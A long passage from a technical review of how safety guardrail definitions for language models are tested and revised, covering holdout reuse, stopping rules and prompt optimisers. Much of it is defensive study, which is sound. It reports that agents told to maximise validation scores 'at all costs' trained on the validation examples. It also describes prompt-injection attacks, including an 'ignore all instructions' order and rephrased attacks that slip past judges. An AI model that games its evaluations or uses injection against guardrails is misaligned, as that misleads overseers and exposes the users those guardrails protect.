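These calculations apply to a held-out set on its first use. If the loop revises the definition in response to the score and then tests on the same set again, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, the new definition depends partly on that set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show how reusing held-out data can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The simulated analyst found attributes slightly correlated with the label, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on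 fresh data. The held-out score was inflated because each selected attribute correlated slightly with the held-out labels by chance, and the classifier combined 500 of these correlations.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can study the training set freely but can only submit questions about the held-out set, such as what share of prohibited prompts a new definition blocks. The algorithm starts with a tolerance, for example 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times it will reveal overfitting. For each question it does the following:

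1. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It checks whether the two differ by more than the tolerance, after adding some random noise to the tolerance.
3. If they don't, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

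The noise keeps any single held-out record from having much influence on an answer. This property is called differential privacy, and Dwork and colleagues prove that it limits overfitting. In their simulation, the false 63% did not appear when the analyst used Thresholdout. When some attributes were truly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

Let m be the number of questions, τ the permitted error, β the permitted chance of failure and B the budget. The number of held-out records required is of the order of

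(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of questions can be enormous because m appears only inside logarithms, but the constants in the proof are large. For 20 questions, an error of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million held-out prompts. Twenty fresh test sets would give the same guarantee with about 6,700 prompts in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's parameters are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with far less data than the proof requires. Still, a loop with only 20 iterations has little need for a method designed for vast numbers of questions.

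*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many versions and see a score each time. If a submission beats the team's best score so far by more than a fixed step, the paper's algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. With a step of 5 points, there can be only about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, which limits how much the team can learn about the test labels.

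For k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error in reporting the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(log(k)/n). Publishing every score in full can produce errors of the order of √(k/n), which grow much faster with the number of submissions. They demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill at prediction:

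1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than chance.
3. Combine them by majority vote.

The combined list matches the leaderboard's hidden labels better than chance but is useless on other data. In a test with 4,000 leaderboard labels, the attack badly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but had only a small effect on the Ladder's. The version of the Ladder tested sets its own step, requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

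The proven bound is again weak for small test sets. With 20 submissions, a step of 10 points and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 4,200 examples to guarantee that the reported best score is within 20 points of the true value.

Both methods work by restricting what the analyst learns from the held-out set. In guardrail loops, however, the language model reads every misclassified prompt, often with an analysis of the error, so neither guarantee applies to the prompts used for revision. The guarantees could apply to a second set of prompts that the model never sees.

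Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large such a hidden set should be. Their system tests each new version of a model and returns only pass or fail. Let H be the number of versions, ε the error tolerance and δ the permitted chance of a wrong result.

- If the developer learns no results until the end, the system needs ln(H/δ) / (2ε²) examples.
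- If the developer learns each result immediately, there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and fails that could have shaped the later versions, so H becomes 2ᴴ and the system needs ln(2ᴴ/δ) / (2ε²).

For 20 versions and 95% confidence, a tolerance of 10 points requires 300 examples in the first case and 843 in the second. A tolerance of 5 points requires 1,199 and 3,372.

Renggli and colleagues found an exception for developers who retire the test set as soon as a version passes. Every earlier result was a fail, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test set, and the smaller figure is enough. A guardrail loop that stops at its target already behaves this way. A developer could therefore keep a hidden file, tell the loop only that a version failed, and stop at the first pass. To allow for 20 attempts, the developer divides the 5% risk by 20 to get 0.25% per attempt. Since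 0.9⁵⁷ is just under 0.25%, 57 hidden prompts per class without a miss would support a claim of 90% coverage, compared with 29 for a single attempt. Larger files could allow some misses. The guarantee would no longer hold if the model read any of the hidden prompts.

### Evidence from competitions and AI agents

Worst-case theory describes what could happen with an unlucky or malicious analyst. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied what usually happens in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), which examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly divides each test set in two. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been lower than their public ones.

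The competitions showed little overfitting overall. Across the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and either score was about as likely to be the higher one. The best submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, showed slightly more sign of it, but the effect was usually under 1 point. A competition with over 35,000 submissions also showed no large effect.

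Only five of the 34 had larger gaps. One hadn't split its data randomly. In three others, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

A self-written guardrail test is much more like the exceptions than the typical case. It may have only 40 prompts, or a few hundred after many iterations. If one language model wrote them all from one short instruction, they may also resemble the brain recordings, which had thousands of examples but only a few independent sources. A guardrail loop also gets a list of the examples it got wrong, whereas Kaggle's participants saw an overall score and had to guess which ones they had missed.

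Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when a classifier chooses among many classes. A guardrail that only chooses between allowed and blocked doesn't get this benefit. With two classes, the worst-case bias after k tests on n examples is of the order of √(k/n). For 20 tests on 40 prompts, √(k/n) is about 0.7, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

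Some of the favourable evidence concerns how well reused tests rank candidates, rather than how accurate their scores are. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) emphasises that public scores predicted the order of submissions on private data well. The same was true when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. But accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, as Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note when reviewing that work in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. A loop can therefore use a reused test to choose the better of two definitions, but a score of 90% on that test may not hold on new data.

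*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed programs that try many settings for a learning algorithm and keep the one with the best validation score. About 60% of runs showed no harm from this selection. In the rest the harm was usually mild, but according to Bertran and colleagues' summary, the chosen settings were sometimes worse than the defaults.

Bertran and colleagues ran their own experiments with AI agents built on Claude Opus, a setup closer to a guardrail loop. The agents repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and checked it on a validation set, for up to several hundred iterations on each of eight tasks. When the agents saw only a score, performance on validation data stayed close to performance on untouched data. Agents that learned only whether each version beat the previous best did as well as those that saw the score, or slightly better.

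The researchers then gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. A guardrail loop does something similar when it copies a failed test prompt into the definition's list of examples.

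This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the examples, because the instruction changed too. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added incorrect labels to encourage memorisation. An ordinary guardrail loop falls between the two conditions, since its model reads individual errors but has no instruction to win by any means necessary. The favourable results also came from validation sets with at least 5,000 examples.

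Bertran and colleagues explain the lack of overfitting by showing that the agents' successful strategies were simple. Another agent could usually reproduce the results from a description of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, which is too short to carry much information about particular validation examples. Guardrail definitions are also short, so they may resist overfitting for the same reason. However, the formal guarantee is weak. For a 250-character description with 95 possible characters in each position, the theorem behind their argument requires about 230,000 test prompts to guarantee an error below 5 points. This figure allows for every possible string, including gibberish. Far fewer strings are sensible definitions, but nobody has a good way to count them.

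### Stopping rules compared

The table assumes fresh prompts that represent real traffic, except where it says otherwise.

| Rule | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a target score | The guardrail reached that score on those prompts | Reused prompts and repeated chances inflate the score |
| Stop after a fixed number of iterations | A limit on cost and on the number of lucky chances | Nothing about quality |
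| Stop when scores no longer rise | Nothing about quality | Noise can hide a gain or imitate one |
| Stop when the lower confidence bound on fresh prompts reaches the target | A known risk of a false pass, if the bound allows for the number of attempts | Needs new prompts in every iteration |
| Sequential test | A known risk of a false pass, however often the developer checks | Needs more prompts than a single planned test of a perfect guardrail |
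| One final test on an untouched set | An unbiased score with a valid confidence interval | Works only once |

Stopping when scores no longer rise is a sensible way to save money, but small tests make it erratic. With a true rate of 80% and 20 fresh prompts in a class, the difference between two successive scores has a standard deviation of nearly 13 points, so a real improvement of 5 points would often look like a decline. Running both definitions on the same prompts reduces the noise, since a prompt that is easy for both doesn't change the difference between their scores.

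Requiring a lower confidence bound of 90% is much safer than requiring a score of 90%. A result of 18 correct out of 20 meets the target score, but its one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 72%. The developer still has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose a guardrail lets through every acceptable prompt but has a TPR just below 90%. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% risk by 20 for each attempt keeps the total risk to at most 5%, but it raises the minimum number of fresh prompts per class from 29 to 57, the same as for the hidden file.

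Sequential tests address a different temptation, to stop testing when the results so far look good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of questions chosen in advance, and can fail if the evaluator uses the data to decide when to stop. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all valid at once, so the evaluator can stop at any point.

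*CELEUS* (2026) takes a related approach with e-processes, which work like a bet against the claim that the guardrail is inadequate. Suppose a developer wants to show that a guardrail's TPR is above 90% and guesses that it is really 97%. The stake starts at 1. Each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.078, and each miss multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the developer loses on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20 if the true rate is 90% or lower. If the stake reaches 20, the developer can stop testing and claim a TPR above 90% with 95% confidence.

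This takes 40 correct verdicts in a row, compared with 29 in a planned test, and each miss adds about 16 more. In return, the developer can check after every prompt and continue after an early miss. A poor guess about the true rate makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it. However, *CELEUS* requires the evaluator to fix the model before drawing the test questions. If the loop revises the definition during the test, the new version needs a new bet with new prompts, and the threshold must rise with the number of versions.

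A final test on an untouched set is the easiest rule to apply and explain. Its score is unbiased whatever happened during refinement, even if the loop reused prompts, chose the best of 20 scores and copied its failures into the examples. If the guardrail fails, revising it and running the same test again turns the untouched set into another validation set. Renggli and colleagues' system raises an alarm when a test set reaches its permitted number of uses. The developers then receive the old set to work with, and someone has to supply a new one.

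### When the prompts are unrepresentative

All of these guarantees apply only to the population the test prompts came from. If a language model wrote them, a 95% confidence interval describes how the guardrail would handle more prompts from that model. The interval also assumes that the labels are correct, so it doesn't account for the model misreading the developer's instruction. The Kaggle evidence has the same limit, because both parts of each test set usually came from the same source. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that differences between test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reusing the test set.

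Even without overfitting, a guardrail's TPR can be 20 points lower in use than on the test if customers phrase their requests differently from the test prompts. Suppose it blocks 95% of direct requests for investment advice and 45% of indirect ones. If 90% of the prohibited test prompts are direct, its TPR on the test is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If real customers ask indirectly half the time, its TPR in use is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%. Testing on a million more prompts in the original proportions would produce a very narrow confidence interval around 90%. The developer could correct the estimate by reweighting the two kinds of request, but would need data from real customers to choose the weights.

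Weighting can't help with requests that the test leaves out completely. If these make up a share u of real violations, and the guardrail blocks a share t of the rest, its true TPR can be anywhere from (1 − u) × t to (1 − u) × t + u. With u at 20% and t at 90%, that is between 72% and 92%. A developer can't determine u from the generated prompts alone and has to estimate it by comparing them with real ones.

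## Experiments on rewriting the definition

Neither Daystrom's documentation nor AWS's post compares scores before and after a revision. Measuring a revision's effect requires keeping the classifying model and the test prompts the same and changing only the definition. Engineers at Uber published an experiment of this kind in October 2026, in *Persona Guardrail*. Their guardrail gives a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a written description of an AI agent's purpose, and the model answers "allow" or "block" for each message.

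### The PAGE benchmark

The engineers built a test set called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It has 2,180 labelled messages for four agents: an office assistant with access to email and calendars, an assistant for the messaging service Slack, a banking assistant and a travel assistant. The roles come from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on AI agents. Of the messages, 1,384 are requests from users and 796 are replies from agents. They come from five sources:

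- AgentDojo's own tasks and attack goals supplied 234.
- Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 972, mostly acceptable requests and replies, plus some off-topic agent replies such as poems.
- Templates produced 582, by inserting details such as an account number or a false identity into set phrasings.
- Another 288 are acceptable requests to one agent, redirected to a different one. A hotel booking is fine for the travel assistant but out of scope for the banking assistant.
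- AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, supplied the remaining 104.

The templates were used partly because Claude refused to write attacks. There were also 180 mixed messages, in which a prohibited request follows an acceptable one.

Claude wrote prompts and Qwen classified them because a model that does both can make the same mistake in each task. Using two model families reduces this risk, though they may still make some of the same mistakes. Claude wrote 836 of the 1,004 acceptable messages, so these are rather uniform, and the false positive rate mostly measures how Qwen classifies Claude's imitations of customer messages.

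The labels follow the same allowlist that the guardrail enforces. As in Daystrom's loop, a high score therefore shows that the model applies the boundary as written, but it doesn't show whether the boundary is in the right place.

### Five definitions compared

The main experiment used the 2,000 messages that were not mixed, of which 1,004 were acceptable, 500 were attacks and 496 were out of scope. The engineers tested five definitions:

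1. a generic description of the agent
2. an allowlist of the requests and replies that the agent's role permits
3. the same allowlist after one revision, in which the engineers studied the messages it got wrong, narrowed entries that were too broad and clarified the limits of the role
4. a blocklist of prohibited requests and replies, with no allowlist
5. an allowlist and a blocklist together.

| Definition | Accuracy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Acceptable messages blocked | Coverage (smaller of TPR and TNR) |
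|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic description | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% | 75.0% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% | 90.1% |
| Revised allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% | 95.3% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 51.0% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% | 91.8% |

Even the generic description caught more than nine in ten attacks, presumably because an order to ignore all instructions looks suspicious whatever the agent is for. A polite request for a hotel room does not, so the model needs a description of the agent's job to classify it correctly. The revision caught 51 more out-of-scope messages but only one more attack, and it wrongly blocked one fewer acceptable message.

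The blocklist caught only 72 of the 496 out-of-scope messages. According to *Persona Guardrail*, this is because a blocklist lists attacks and doesn't describe the agent's function. A longer blocklist might have done better on PAGE, where more than half of the out-of-scope messages are tasks for one of three other agents and would be easy to list. But real users can go off topic in far more ways.

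Combining the lists caught 27 more prohibited messages than the revised allowlist alone, but blocked 46 more acceptable ones. The TPR rose from 95.3% to 98.0% while the TNR fell from 96.4% to 91.8%, so coverage fell too. Half of the messages in PAGE are prohibited, which makes the combination look better than it would if prohibited messages were rare. If 1 in 1,000 real requests were prohibited, adding the blocklist would stop about 27 more violations per million requests and block about 46,000 more acceptable ones. The combination might still suit an agent for which a single successful attack would do serious harm, since it cut missed attacks from 15 to 4.

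Results also differed between agents, which the averages do not show. The revised allowlist blocked 98.4% of out-of-scope messages for the banking assistant but 85.6% for the Slack assistant. The banking assistant's high block rate came with a false positive rate of 6.4%, compared with 0.8% for the travel assistant.

The guardrail's score depends on whether the rule should block mixed messages. The revised allowlist blocked 92.2% of them. Accuracy on the full benchmark is 95.6% if blocking them is correct and 88.6% if they should be allowed for the sake of the acceptable part, although the guardrail's verdicts are the same in both cases. A loop can optimise for either answer, but the developer has to choose one.

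### How much of the gain holds on unseen messages

The engineers revised the allowlist after studying its errors on PAGE, then scored the revision on the same benchmark, so part of the improvement could be specific to those messages. An appendix to *Persona Guardrail* addresses this by splitting PAGE into halves, and separately into thirds, and scoring each version on a part that was not used to write it. It also adds a second revision, based on the first revision's errors in the second part.

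| Split | Version | Part scored | Accuracy | Prohibited messages missed | Acceptable messages blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Original | First | 92.4% | 11.0% | 4.2% | 81.5% |
| Halves | First revision | Second | 96.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 93.6% |
| Thirds | Original | First | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 81.2% |
| Thirds | First revision | Second | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 93.9% |
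| Thirds | Second revision | Third | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 95.8% |

*Persona Guardrail* presents the rising accuracy as confirmation that the gains are real. But no two versions were tested on the same set of messages, and the first half seems to have been harder. The original allowlist scored 93.2% on all 2,000 messages and 92.4% on the first half, so it scored about 94.0% on the second, assuming the halves were equal in size. The first revision scored 96.0% on the second half, a gain of about 2 points rather than the 3.6 the table suggests. By the same arithmetic, the gain on the first half was about 3.3 points. Some overfitting could explain the larger gain on the first half, but so could chance.

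A gain of 2 points is still worthwhile because it comes from the hardest category, out-of-scope messages. Their detection rate on the second half rose from about 85% to 93.6%, while the other rates hardly changed. However, according to the appendix, the first revision is the allowlist from the main experiment, which the engineers appear to have revised using errors from the whole benchmark. If so, the second half was not really unseen, and 2 points overstates the gain.

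The evidence for the second revision is much weaker. Each third has about 667 messages, so a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The second revision missed fewer prohibited messages but blocked more acceptable ones, which may only mean that it was stricter.

Splitting at random has another limitation when many of the messages were generated from templates. Two attacks that differ only in the account number can end up in different halves, so the second half may test little that the first did not.

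### How prompt optimisers work

Automatic prompt optimisers can do the engineers' part of such a revision. They propose an edit based on a description of the errors, score the new text, and keep or reject it. Researchers developed them for prompts of all kinds, so they can also revise a guardrail definition, which is a prompt whose output is a verdict.

One approach uses textual gradients. In ordinary machine learning, a gradient shows how to adjust a model's numerical parameters to reduce its error. In ProTeGi, an optimiser from 2023, the gradient is a written description of what is wrong with the prompt. A language model writes this description after reading some misclassified examples. It might say, for instance, that the prompt doesn't mention requests disguised as fiction. A second model call edits the prompt to correct that fault. ProTeGi makes several such edits, scores the resulting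 prompts, keeps the best few and repeats the process from those.

*GEPA* (2025) introduced a method that keeps a more varied set of candidates. Applied to a guardrail, it works roughly as follows:

1. Run the current definition on a small batch of labelled training prompts.
2. Give a language model, called the reflector, the score and written feedback, such as which errors were missed attacks and which were acceptable prompts wrongly blocked.
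3. Have the reflector rewrite the definition.
4. If the new definition does better on the batch, score it on every prompt in a separate validation set.
5. Keep each definition that does best on at least one validation prompt. This collection is called the Pareto frontier.
6. Choose the next definition to revise at random from the frontier, favouring those that lead on more prompts, and return to step 1.

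GEPA can also merge two definitions from the frontier. For example, one version of a bank's definition might work well on fictional framings and another on questions about savings accounts. A loop that kept only the version with the best average score would lose one of these strengths, whereas GEPA keeps both and may merge them.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a setup in which the reflector never sees the validation prompts, which makes it harder for the reflector to tailor a definition to them. The optimiser still uses scores on those prompts to choose between candidates, so an unbiased estimate of the chosen definition's performance requires a third set.

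### Optimisers tested on safety rules

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) compared three optimisers with held-out tests. One task was to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a message or document. All three optimisers started with the same four-line definition, which told the model to block a message that "looks like an attack or tries to trick the system". GPT-5.4-mini wrote the revisions, and one optimiser, MIPROv2, also added worked examples to the prompt. The labels came from existing datasets.

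Each cell gives TPR, then TNR, on the held-out set. The BIPIA dataset hides its attacks in documents, while Deepset consists of direct messages.

| Definition | BIPIA, GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA, GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset, GPT-4o-mini | Deepset, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40%, 90% | 62%, 93% | 71%, 92% | 65%, 97% |
| ProTeGi | 81%, 80% | 85%, 78% | 93%, 95% | 89%, 99% |
| GEPA | 67%, 90% | 60%, 95% | 84%, 95% | 85%, 100% |
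| MIPROv2 | 63%, 88% | 79%, 88% | 71%, 97% | 76%, 99% |

Coverage rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, often by a lot, so rewriting the definition can help on unseen prompts from the same source. But the starting definition was very vague, so a careful human author might have achieved some of the gain on the first attempt. The Deepset figures are rough because its held-out set has only 55 attacks.

GEPA failed to reduce missed attacks on BIPIA with GPT-5.4-mini. Its definition missed 40%, compared with 38% for the original. ProTeGi's definition caught many more attacks in the same test but blocked 22% of acceptable documents, up from 7%. All three optimisers maximised average accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so a developer could not tell in advance which kind would increase.

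Jawad and colleagues' own method, CRISP, lets the developer set a limit on missed attacks. It divides the data into a training set, a hidden certification set and a final test set. Each round makes up to two revisions:

1. CRISP takes the definition that allows the most acceptable training prompts, among those that already meet the limit. It shows the rewriting model up to three acceptable prompts that this definition wrongly blocked and up to three attacks that it caught, and asks for a version that allows the former.
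2. It takes the definition that misses the fewest training attacks, among those that do not yet meet the limit. It shows the model up to three missed attacks and up to three acceptable prompts that got through, and asks for a version that blocks the former.

The rewriting model also has instructions to keep the text short to avoid overfitting. CRISP then checks each new definition against the hidden attacks, using a procedure similar to Thresholdout that reveals very little about them. At the end, it picks the certified definition that allows the most acceptable prompts in the certification set, which the search has not used.

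On BIPIA with a 20% limit, GPT-5.4-mini missed 14% of the held-out attacks and allowed 85% of acceptable documents. With a 10% limit, it missed 1% and allowed 78%. Jawad and colleagues also ran CRISP on 50 random splits of the data at each of two limits. It found a certifiable definition in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 definitions stayed within the limit on the test set.

Most of the improvement came in the early rounds of rewriting. In one run, the original definition could not be certified, the first revision allowed 50% of acceptable held-out documents, and the revision from the tenth round allowed 83%. Another 30 rounds brought no further improvement. Daystrom's maintainer also reported that the best results come in the first few iterations.

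The certificate covers single messages from the same source as the data. Jawad and colleagues also tested up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier. They counted an attack as successful if any version got through. MIPROv2's definition let through 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts, and GEPA's did so within 100. CRISP's strictest definition let through at most 7%, or 2 of the 30, but it allowed only 58% of acceptable documents in the ordinary test.

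*MAS-Guard* (2026), a project on guardrails for multi-agent systems, limits false positives rather than false negatives. An AI agent edits the definition to raise the average of the true positive and true negative rates while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%. The agent cannot change the scoring code, and its tuning data come from different datasets than the final tests.

### A definition frozen before its test

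Park, Kim and Shim (2026) split their data more carefully in *PolicyGuard*. Their guardrail stops programmers from sending passwords, personal data and confidential business information to AI coding agents. It uses a 106-line definition revised by hand. The 2,000 test prompts are synthetic, but the researchers put all prompts from each template family in the same set, so no test prompt was a near copy of one used for revision. They revised the definition on a validation set until the share of sensitive prompts blocked improved by less than 1% in two successive iterations. They then froze the definition and ran the final tests once.

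On the larger final set, the guardrail blocked 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of 559 acceptable ones (3.0%). With only a one-line instruction, the same model blocked 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. The revisions took about 15 minutes and added ten lines. The most useful one was an instruction to block text with Korean confidentiality markings. The result shows that a detailed definition works well, but Park and colleagues do not report results for the unrevised definition on the final set, so we cannot tell how much the revisions helped.

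The guardrail made no errors on a second final set of 217 prompts. If its accuracy were 96.8%, as measured on the larger set, it would get 217 independent prompts all right less than once in 1,000 attempts. The two sets therefore probably differed in difficulty, perhaps because each contained only a limited number of template families. If so, the accuracy estimates are more uncertain than the number of prompts implies.

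### Drafting from web research

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for improving a definition through web research, without using classification errors. The system starts with one sentence about what to prohibit. In each of three rounds, a language model looks for gaps, searches the web, extracts rules from the results and organises them into sections. A fixed model then classifies content using the finished definition.

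On Markov and colleagues' moderation benchmark, the average F1 score rose from 0.752 to 0.792 with Llama 3.1 8B as the classifier, and from 0.810 to 0.831 with Qwen2.5 7B. The gains varied by category. With Llama, F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.717 for violence but fell from 0.916 to 0.910 for sexual content. When six randomly chosen examples replaced the research, both classifiers performed worse than with the single sentence.

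Some of the generated rules were poor. One, based on a newspaper report about sex offenders' language, associated sexual messages with fewer first-person pronouns. Another was a warning that phrases such as "bite the bullet" contribute to desensitisation to violence. A person reviewing the definition would probably have removed both.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system on an advertising company's internal rules. For exploitative advertisements, the generated section had an F1 score of 0.908, compared with 0.920 for the experts' section. For misleading financial claims, the generated section scored 0.597 and the experts' section 0.833. The financial rules depended on company-specific compliance language and disclaimers, which are hard to find through a web search. A bank's exemption for its own savings products would probably cause the same difficulty.

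### What rewriting can and cannot fix

Rewriting works best when the original definition omits something the developer knows. Uber's allowlist added the agents' scope, and Park and colleagues' extra lines added the Korean markings. Rewriting can also remove ambiguity. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, contrasts a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence against members of listed groups. The model has to rely on its own associations with "offensive" to apply the first, while the second has specific wording it can apply. To find unclear passages, the project had a language model write an alternative version of a policy, labelled the same content under both versions and reviewed the mismatches by hand.

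A rewrite can raise the score without making the rule clearer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed, and asked models to judge the same agent behaviour under each version. After subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt runs twice, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. For three of the four smaller models, the most disruptive change was moving an exception to the start of the policy. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than repeating the same prompt did. Some changes may correct a verdict and others may introduce an error, so accuracy may change by less than 9.1 points. But an optimiser that tries dozens of wordings could gain 2 points just by picking one that happens to suit the test.

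Optimised text can also become too specific. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that still do well on held-out examples from the original source but get worse on related tasks. These prompts often grow longer as optimisation adds narrow instructions. An ordinary held-out set would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the same source as the training examples.

PolicyGuard classifies one prompt at a time, so it misses cases where an earlier message established that something was confidential. Rewriting the definition cannot fix this, because the classifier never receives the earlier message.

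The classifying model also limits what a definition can achieve. Park and colleagues gave the same frozen definition to four models. Their main model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, blocked 96.5% of sensitive prompts. Llama 3.1 8B blocked only 64.1%, and it wrongly blocked 14.7% of acceptable prompts. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, because the similarly sized Ministral 8B blocked 89.7% of sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 6.3% of acceptable ones.

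Park and colleagues did not try revising the definition around Llama's own errors, which might have improved its results. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar experiment on checking whether citations are genuine. There, GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5's results on held-out data, but the model still fell short of larger models that used the original prompt. Uber's engineers addressed the problem by choosing a more capable classifier. In tests for one of the company's agents, Qwen2.5-3B allowed only 49–67% of acceptable requests, depending on the test set, while Qwen3-30B-A3B allowed 99–100%.

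## Experiments on training classifiers from generated prompts

A developer can have a language model expand a written definition into hundreds or thousands of labelled prompts, then fine-tune a small classifier on them, instead of giving the definition directly to the model that classifies messages. Any fault in the prompts carries over to the classifier. The prompts may be worded differently from real messages, they may be too similar to each other, or some may have the wrong labels.

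### An early version

Chua and colleagues published a version of this method in 2024 for developers whose chatbots had no users yet. They first defined an off-topic prompt and listed awkward cases, such as very short, vague or multilingual prompts. From this description, GPT-4o wrote more than 2 million pairs, each containing a system prompt and a user prompt that was either relevant or irrelevant to it. To make the pairs more varied, the researchers changed the subject, style and length they asked for, inserted random seed words and adjusted the sampling settings. They then trained two small classifiers on a fraction of the pairs.

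Both classifiers receive the system prompt along with the user's message. They therefore learn to recognise when a message is irrelevant to a stated purpose, and a developer can use them for a new chatbot without retraining. One, a cross-encoder, reads both texts together. The other, a bi-encoder, converts each text into numbers separately and then compares them.

| Test | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
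|---|---|---|
| Held-out GPT-4o pairs (F1) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| JailbreakBench (F1) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| HarmBench (TPR) | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM (TPR) | 78% | 97% |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore (TPR) | 74% | 86% |

Training clearly worked, since the cross-encoder's F1 on the generated pairs was only 0.68 beforehand. But GPT-4o mini reached 0.97 on the same pairs without training examples, so the classifiers' main advantage over a language model was speed. The classifiers also did fairly well on pairs from other generators. On almost 30,000 pairs written by Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder caught 94% of the off-topic prompts and the bi-encoder 90%, compared with 99% and 95% on GPT-4o's pairs.

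A developer choosing between the two classifiers on the generated test would have picked the cross-encoder, which did worse on all four external datasets. However, JailbreakBench, one of the four, is an awkward test of relevance. Chua and colleagues paired its prompts with random system prompts, so most of its harmless prompts were presumably off-topic too, yet blocking them counts as a mistake. The other three datasets contain mostly harmful prompts and can't show how often a classifier blocks acceptable ones. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the off-topic guardrail internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no error rates from that use.

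### Making generated prompts resemble real ones

Chua and colleagues wrote their instructions to the generator by hand. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, built a loop at JPMorgan that rewrites those instructions until the generated prompts look real. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. In Fence, language models play both parts:

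1. The generator writes prohibited prompts. It works from a written definition of the guardrail and a sample of real, acceptable queries, and can either invent new prompts or alter the real ones.
2. The discriminator sees one real and one synthetic prompt at a time. It knows that exactly one of them is synthetic, decides which, and explains why.
3. The system pools these explanations and extracts two lists of features, those that gave synthetic prompts away and those that made them pass as real.
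4. The optimiser rewrites the generator's instructions to get fewer features from the first list and more from the second.

If p is the generator's instructions, the update is

p(t+1) = O(p(t), S_helpful, S_confusing)

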